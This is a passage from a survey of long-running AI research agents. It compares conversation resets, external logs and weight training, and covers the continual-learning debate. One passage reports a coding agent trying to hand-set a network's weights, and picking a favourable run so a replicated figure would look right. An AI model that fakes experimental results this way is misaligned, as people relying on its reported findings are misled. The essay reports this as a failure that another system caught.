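| Method | Old conversation | Earlier results | Code available after a reset | Run length | Who decides what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
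| Tan and colleagues | Cleared three times | Removed | Best program only | $20 to $40 | Harness |
| Cai and colleagues | Cleared twice | Kept if the files contain them | The whole workspace | 5 to 107 hours | Agent |
| Farahbakhsh and colleagues | Cleared after a stall or when costly | Kept in a database | All submitted programs | $10 to $200 on most tasks | Agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Never carried over | Kept, but Workers see few | The Worker's program or the best overall | 200 million to 1 billion tokens | Harness |
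| Tam and colleagues, with folding | Never carried over | Kept as digests and full records | All programs | 50 to 100 trials | Model |

The Engram ablation comes closest to testing both questions together. Most of Engram's gain came from fresh sessions and a smaller part from the digest and archive, which supports clearing the conversation and keeping the record. A test of guidance in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' paper supports the same approach. New agents started from 15 saved points in the test's runs. With advice drawn from earlier sessions, they beat the previous best within two programs in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent without it. But a stronger model wrote the advice, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's knowledge.

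More access to the record can worsen results, even for fresh agents. When Zhang and colleagues let Workers read the full record and one another's programs, a run on the processor routine ended at 1,336 cycles, worse than the normal system's average of 1,112 over three runs. This was the only complete run with full access, but shorter tests with full access also did worse, by 5 to 11 cycles. The Advisor, too, did better with the harness's summary than with the raw record. In two tests on the same routine, removing the summary reduced further progress by 23 and 69 per cent.

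A likely explanation is that an agent chooses experiments better with an overview of what has failed, but needs the details of only a few trials to write the code. Folding provides both, though Tam and colleagues did not test agents with continuing sessions, such as Claude Code.

It is unclear whether old files also anchor an agent. On the contest problem, Cai and colleagues cleared only the conversation and saw no gain, while Tan and colleagues also cleared the old programs and did see a gain. The two tests used different models, budgets and harnesses, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that old files anchor the agent. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would restart the same stalled search twice with an empty conversation, once with the full record and once with only the best program.

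### When to reset and what to keep

Waiting for a clear plateau before resetting often fails. In early versions of fork-and-flush, the harness was supposed to reset after a long stall, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before it did. Tiny improvements kept ending stalls before they were long enough to trigger a reset, and the cost of a step varied too much for one spending limit to suit every run. A fixed schedule avoids both problems. Resetting once, at 50 per cent of the budget, and resetting twice, at 33 and 66 per cent, both beat a single run on all six tasks tested.

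Patience is also less rewarding than a simple calculation suggests. If every trial had the same chance *p* of improving the best score, *k* failures in a row would still be compatible with a *p* of about 3/*k*. The chance of an improvement in the next *k*/3 trials could then be as high as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{3}{k}\right)^{k/3}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%$$

In the pooled runs that Lin and colleagues studied, the actual rate was usually below 15 per cent. Within a run, every additional ten trials without improvement lowered the odds of escape by about 9 per cent.

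Lin and colleagues also simulated stopping stalled runs and using the rest of a 50-trial budget for new runs from scratch. On a shape-packing problem, this raised the average best score by 18.9 points. The best stopping point ranged from 2 to 22 trials without improvement, depending on the problem, model and search method, so a threshold from one project may not suit another.

Together, the results suggest the following rule for a long-running agent. Experiments directly support the first two steps, and the others are inferences.

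1. Clear the conversation at about one-third and two-thirds of the budget. If earlier runs of the same set-up are available, use them to choose a better threshold.
2. Start several fresh agents from the best program, give each a small share of the budget, and continue with the one that does best.
3. Reset early if the agent repeatedly ends its turn without running an experiment. Such turns cost money and produce no results.
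4. Keep the complete log outside the conversation. Give the new agent the best program, its score and a short list of tested failures with their conditions, and let it look up exact records when it needs them.
5. If the fresh agents return to the same approach, give at least one of them only the task and the best program. If that fails too, start one without the program.
6. Don't reset a short run that is still improving, or discard working files just because a reset is due.

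The last step is partly a precaution, based on evidence from a different kind of work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, found that resetting the code environment helped agents that had been doing badly but hurt those that had been doing well. If a research agent's files are in good order, it is therefore safer to try a new conversation with the same files first.

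## External records compared with changing the model's weights

Every remedy so far changes what the model reads. A harness can also change the model itself, by training it on the results of its own trials while the search runs. In the earlier formula, the weights then gain a subscript:

$$c_t = \Gamma(H_{t-1};\, \tau), \qquad x_t \sim A_{\theta_t}(\,\cdot \mid \tau,\, c_t)$$

Experience now reaches the next program by two routes, the text *c*ₜ and the weights θₜ.

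Weights can store some lessons more effectively than text. A log can record that a certain kind of edit usually fails, but the model has to find the entry and act on it, and Amazon's agent kept retesting 100 epochs despite a written ban. Training can make the model less likely to try such an edit even when the prompt doesn't mention it. It can also draw on far more trials than fit in a prompt. But nobody can read, correct or delete a single conclusion in the weights, as they can with a log entry.

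### Training on top of a program database

*ThetaEvolve* adds training to OpenEvolve's program database. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that attempts with high scores become more likely. Each step works as follows:

1. The harness draws 32 parent programs from a database that can hold 10,000, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve.
2. The model writes 16 edited versions of each parent, which makes 512 new programs.
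3. The evaluator scores them. A reply with no edit gets −0.4, an edit that changes nothing gets −0.3, a program that produces no solution gets −0.2, and an invalid solution gets −0.1.
4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the 16 versions of each parent with one another and makes the better ones more likely in future.
5. The harness adds the new programs to the database.

The harness also penalises copies of any stored program. Most edits to a good program make it worse, so without this penalty the model could earn a high reward by repeating the best program it had seen.

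The experiments used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights. The table compares each trained model with a frozen one that used the same kind of database. It gives the average best score over three runs.

| Task and model | Better result | Trained | Frozen, equal steps | Frozen, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 1.5 billion | Higher | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 |
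| Circle packing, 8 billion | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 1.5 billion | Lower | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 8 billion | Lower | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Matrix with a large determinant, 1.5 billion | Higher | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 |
| Matrix with a large determinant, 8 billion | Higher | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |
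| Second autocorrelation inequality, 8 billion | Higher | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

The trained model did better than the frozen model in all seven comparisons when both had the same number of steps. It still did better in six when the frozen model had more steps (three times as many for the smaller model and about one and a half times for the larger). The exception was the matrix task, where the smaller frozen model caught up on average, though its best run was still worse. Training adds computation to every step, so the comparison with extra steps is probably fairer.

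Training greatly improved the small model's circle packing but made almost no difference to the larger model's, which was close to the best known packing with or without it. Even with its weights frozen, the 8-billion-parameter model packed the circles slightly better than AlphaEvolve had, so beating AlphaEvolve didn't depend on training.

### Training for one exceptional solution

GRPO rewards a model for doing well on average, but a search for a record needs only one excellent program. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a system designed to find that one program rather than to raise the average. It trains gpt-oss-120b on a single problem for 50 steps. In each step, the harness chooses eight stored solutions and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one. The evaluator scores the attempts, and the harness stores the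 results and updates the weights. The update changes only a small set of added weights, which keeps the cost of a run to about \$500.

The harness chooses the solutions with the highest values of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Here *Q*(*s*) is the best score that any attempt starting from solution *s* has reached, *P*(*s*) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store, and *n*(*s*) is the number of times the harness has built on *s* or its descendants. *T* is the total number of times the harness has chosen a solution to build on, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours solutions that the harness has rarely built on. Camyla's rule for research proposals is similar but uses the average result instead of the best, which would penalise a solution that led to many failures and one breakthrough.

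The training objective also favours the best attempt:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big], \qquad w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]}$$

*R* is the score of attempt *a*, and π is the model. Training makes an attempt more likely if *w* is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1, ignoring a term that keeps the model close to its original weights. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, and β is 2. Then *w* is 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so training makes only the best attempt more likely. An objective based on the average score would neither encourage nor discourage the middle attempt, because its score equals the average. A larger β concentrates the reward further on the top attempt. The harness sets β separately for each starting solution, because a high value makes early training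 unstable and a low one gives too little credit for the tiny improvements that come late.

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best results by people or AI known in January 2026, and with 25,600 independent samples from the same model, the number of attempts in a full run.

| Problem | Better result | Best earlier result | Independent samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
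| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-processor routine, in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling programming contest | Higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

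TTT-Discover set a record on six of these seven problems. In a second GPU competition, its programs were no faster than the best human entry. These results don't isolate the effect of training, because the independent samples had neither training nor a store. On the overlap problem, even those samples beat the earlier record.

### The store and the training taken apart

The ablation on the GPU routine separates the effect of external records from the effect of changing the model's weights. Each version had the same number of attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the programs with their own evaluator, so their figures differ slightly from the competition's.

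| Version | Fastest program, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| No store, frozen model | 5,352 |
| No store, trained model | 5,274 |
| Store, frozen model | 2,061 |
| Store, trained for the average score | 1,986 |
| Store, trained for the best score | 1,203 |

Training without a store barely helped. The store alone made the best program 2.6 times as fast, and adding training for the best score made it another 1.7 times as fast. Only the versions that combined the store with training for the best score beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. Training for the average score was not enough.

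*ThetaEvolve* reports the same pattern. When every attempt began from the original program, a trained model did worse than a frozen model that used the database. This is probably because a model almost never writes an advanced program in one attempt, so without stored intermediate programs, training has few good attempts to reward. Training therefore depends on the database, at least for problems that take many small improvements to solve.

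However, the frozen version in this ablation had a fairly thin record, a store of solutions to start from but no digests, lessons or lists of failures. The ablation shows that training adds something to a store of programs, but not that it would add as much to folding or a searchable log, both of which helped frozen models in other experiments. It also covers only one problem, with one reported result for each version.

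Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a frozen model with OpenEvolve, which puts more history into each prompt. It scored 0.380965 on the overlap problem, worse than independent samples, but its prompts grew so long that many replies ran out of room in the 32,768-token window. On the noise-removal task, OpenEvolve scored 0.70 and TTT-Discover 0.71, so training may add little on some problems.

### Whether the gain carries over

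Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model to find a single solution, and they don't expect the model to help with other problems. The solution can still be useful elsewhere. For example, one program was found by measuring speed on one type of processor, but it also beat the best human entries on three others.

*ThetaEvolve* does test whether the trained model transfers to other tasks. The researchers took the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze it, and used it on mathematical tasks it had not trained on. On average it did much better than the original model, often matching models trained on those tasks, though the best scores improved only slightly. A further test suggests that the model had learned more than the required edit format. When the researchers rewarded it only for well-formed edits, its average on the third autocorrelation inequality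 was 1.6783, no better than the frozen model's 1.6766.

This is encouraging evidence that training can teach a general skill at improving programs. But the new tasks had the same format and the same kind of evaluator, and the model was very small. A large model may already have most of that skill. The checkpoint also came from the best of the training runs, which may make the result look better than a typical run would.

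Text can transfer too, as ML-Master's library of advice from 407 competitions showed. It also has the advantage that another model can read it, whereas weights trained into one model don't move to its successor. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) partly avoids this problem by training only a small model that proposes high-level changes. A larger generator, which the method doesn't train, writes the complete solutions. This also avoids the cost of training the larger model.

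Training can also make a model better at using a written record. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) tests this on the files of an invented law firm, an invented retailer's data and Engram's own workspace. (This Engram is a company, not the research system by Karimi and colleagues.) One agent wrote the notes, and the company then trained a second model to answer questions with them. With the notes, prompt and harness held fixed, training raised the model's accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. The trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had learned how to consult notes rather than what they contained.

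The result comes from a company that works on AI memory, and the tasks were office questions, not experiments. But it agrees with the work by Yang and colleagues, in which a searchable log helped with a research task only after training. Part of what looks like a fault in a record may be the model's lack of skill in reading it.

### Faraday

A model can also train on many research tasks in advance and then work with fixed weights. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. Their tasks cover 310 figures from 100 papers. For each figure, the agent receives the paper with that figure blacked out and has one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor. Most of the original experiments are too large to run within those limits, so the agent has to decide how to shrink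 them while preserving what they were meant to show.

Faraday plans the work and delegates coding to Codex, which runs GPT-5.5. No simple formula can score a replication, so another model judges each attempt using criteria written for that task. The criteria include whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent cheated. The judge also estimates which turns mattered most, and training gives those turns more weight.

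Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex, and GLM-5.2 in Claude Code. They also tested Faraday's base model, Qwen3.6-27B, in the same simple harness as Faraday and with the same access to Codex. Each agent made eight attempts at every task. Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 73 per cent of the 242 machine-learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60 per cent of 68 new tasks about AI in other sciences. On the new tasks, its average score was 6 per cent above Claude's and 8 per cent above Codex's. The untrained base model performed worst, so Faraday's improvement came from training, not the harness.

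In one replication, a small network failed to learn a rhythm. The coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand so that the figure would look right. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. When Codex worked alone, it nudged the network towards the desired output and chose a version that happened to show it. A written rule could forbid such shortcuts, but the agent would still have to recognise them in an unfamiliar experiment.

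Falck and colleagues also tested whether written advice could replace the training. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions for Codex after reading all the earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final instructions correctly described the recurring mistakes, but Codex's score barely changed.

This is the closest these papers come to directly comparing text with changes to the weights, but the conditions were unequal. The 24 rounds produced 1,920 attempts, while Faraday's training ran for at least 635 steps of 80 attempts each, or about 50,000 attempts. The advice also went to a different model from the one Falck and colleagues trained, and it was a single prompt rather than a record the agent could search.

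The scores also warrant some caution because the same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the final results. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, although the experts didn't agree closely with one another either. Human reviewers preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases where the judge gave Faraday a strong advantage.

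Falck and colleagues hope that Faraday is a step towards agents that can do long research projects without complex harnesses, but the evidence so far covers short ones. Faraday keeps its whole conversation in the context window and never condenses it. In a test with up to eight hours and eight processors, it beat Claude on five of eight tasks, with one attempt each. The researchers chose eight hours because the window would last roughly that long. A longer project would still need some record outside the window, since Faraday's weights don't change while it works.

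### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training, as people do in a job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers, calls its absence a "huge bottleneck". He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce the Dwarkesh Podcast. The tools did passable work but didn't get better at it. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Patel gave the example of a video editor who comes to understand the audience and Patel's taste over six months. Patel sees no comparable way to help a model improve.

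Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this is a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues on more theoretical grounds that a model reading its context can choose only among explanations it can already form. If the right one isn't among them, a longer context won't supply it.

Amodei replied to Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning from context "may just be enough" for systems that work like a country of geniuses. Amodei said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that longer contexts are an engineering problem. He also thought there was a good chance that continual learning would arrive within a year or two.

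Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and notes that updating a deployed model often makes it forget other things. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* presents very long contexts as one way to approach continual learning. It reports that context lengths have grown about thirtyfold a year, but says very long contexts may be slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

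When Amodei and Patel discussed programming, Amodei said that few people complain that Claude lacks a year's familiarity with their code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if reading the code is enough, then everything a person learned on the job was available in text. They therefore disagree partly about how much of a job people have written down or could write down.

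### What these systems say about the dispute

Automated experiments are a favourable case for Amodei's side because their code, scores and errors are already text, and a program can log them without anyone having to explain what they know. Épi set its records without changing any model's weights. In the graphics-processor ablation, the store also contributed more than training.

The same ablation gives Patel's side some support. With the weights frozen, the average and best scores stopped improving, although new programs kept entering the store. Training raised scores beyond that plateau. Faraday's result suggests that training can also improve behaviour that written instructions failed to change.

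But TTT-Discover doesn't learn the way Patel wants. It made 25,600 scored attempts at one problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume 16,000 tokens per attempt in their cost estimate, so the model would have written about 410 million tokens. A person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood, according to an estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An editor can learn from a few unscored remarks about one video.

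The number of attempts also limits where this kind of training is practical. For Parameter Golf, 25,600 trials would take up to about 68,000 processor-hours. On Amazon's slower system, they would take at least 26 years if run one at a time. With a few hundred slow trials, a written record is the more realistic option, because a model can use a single failure as soon as it reads about it. TTT-Discover also needs graded scores, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass-or-fail problems to future work.

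Faraday avoids this by training before the project starts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls this "pre-baking" skills and argues that it would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. But for someone using a research agent, a skill learned in advance may be just as good as one learned on the job, if the new project calls for it. A model can learn what happened in last week's experiments from a log, but not from training in advance.

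### Knowledge outside the score

Almost all of these tests begin after someone has chosen the problem and how to measure success. That choice can matter more than the search, as it did when Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality. A system would not have scored higher in the original set-up for suggesting that change.

A researcher also has to judge whether the score still reflects the real aim. TTT-Discover's program for cleaning single-cell data beat the standard method on the benchmark, but Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed it, warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that research is still held up where models have worse judgement or can't check their own work well enough.

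Faraday's tasks measure some of this judgement, such as how to fill in a missing method and what to keep when an experiment has to be scaled down, but the paper still supplies the question and the claim to test. Falck and colleagues tried 20 variations with a different dataset or claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19. However, Claude wrote the variations, and nobody had compared the judge's choices with people's on tasks of that kind.

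The ability to choose research questions is hard to test because the result of a choice may take months to appear, and a research group makes few such choices in a year. That leaves little to train on and few comparable cases to store in a log. Most of the runs described here lasted between an hour and a few days. Amazon's project was longer, but people gave directions between runs. A proper test would give agents several open problems and let them decide which to pursue and which to drop. It would compare a frozen model with a trained one, give both the same full record, and judge their choices only once the results were in.
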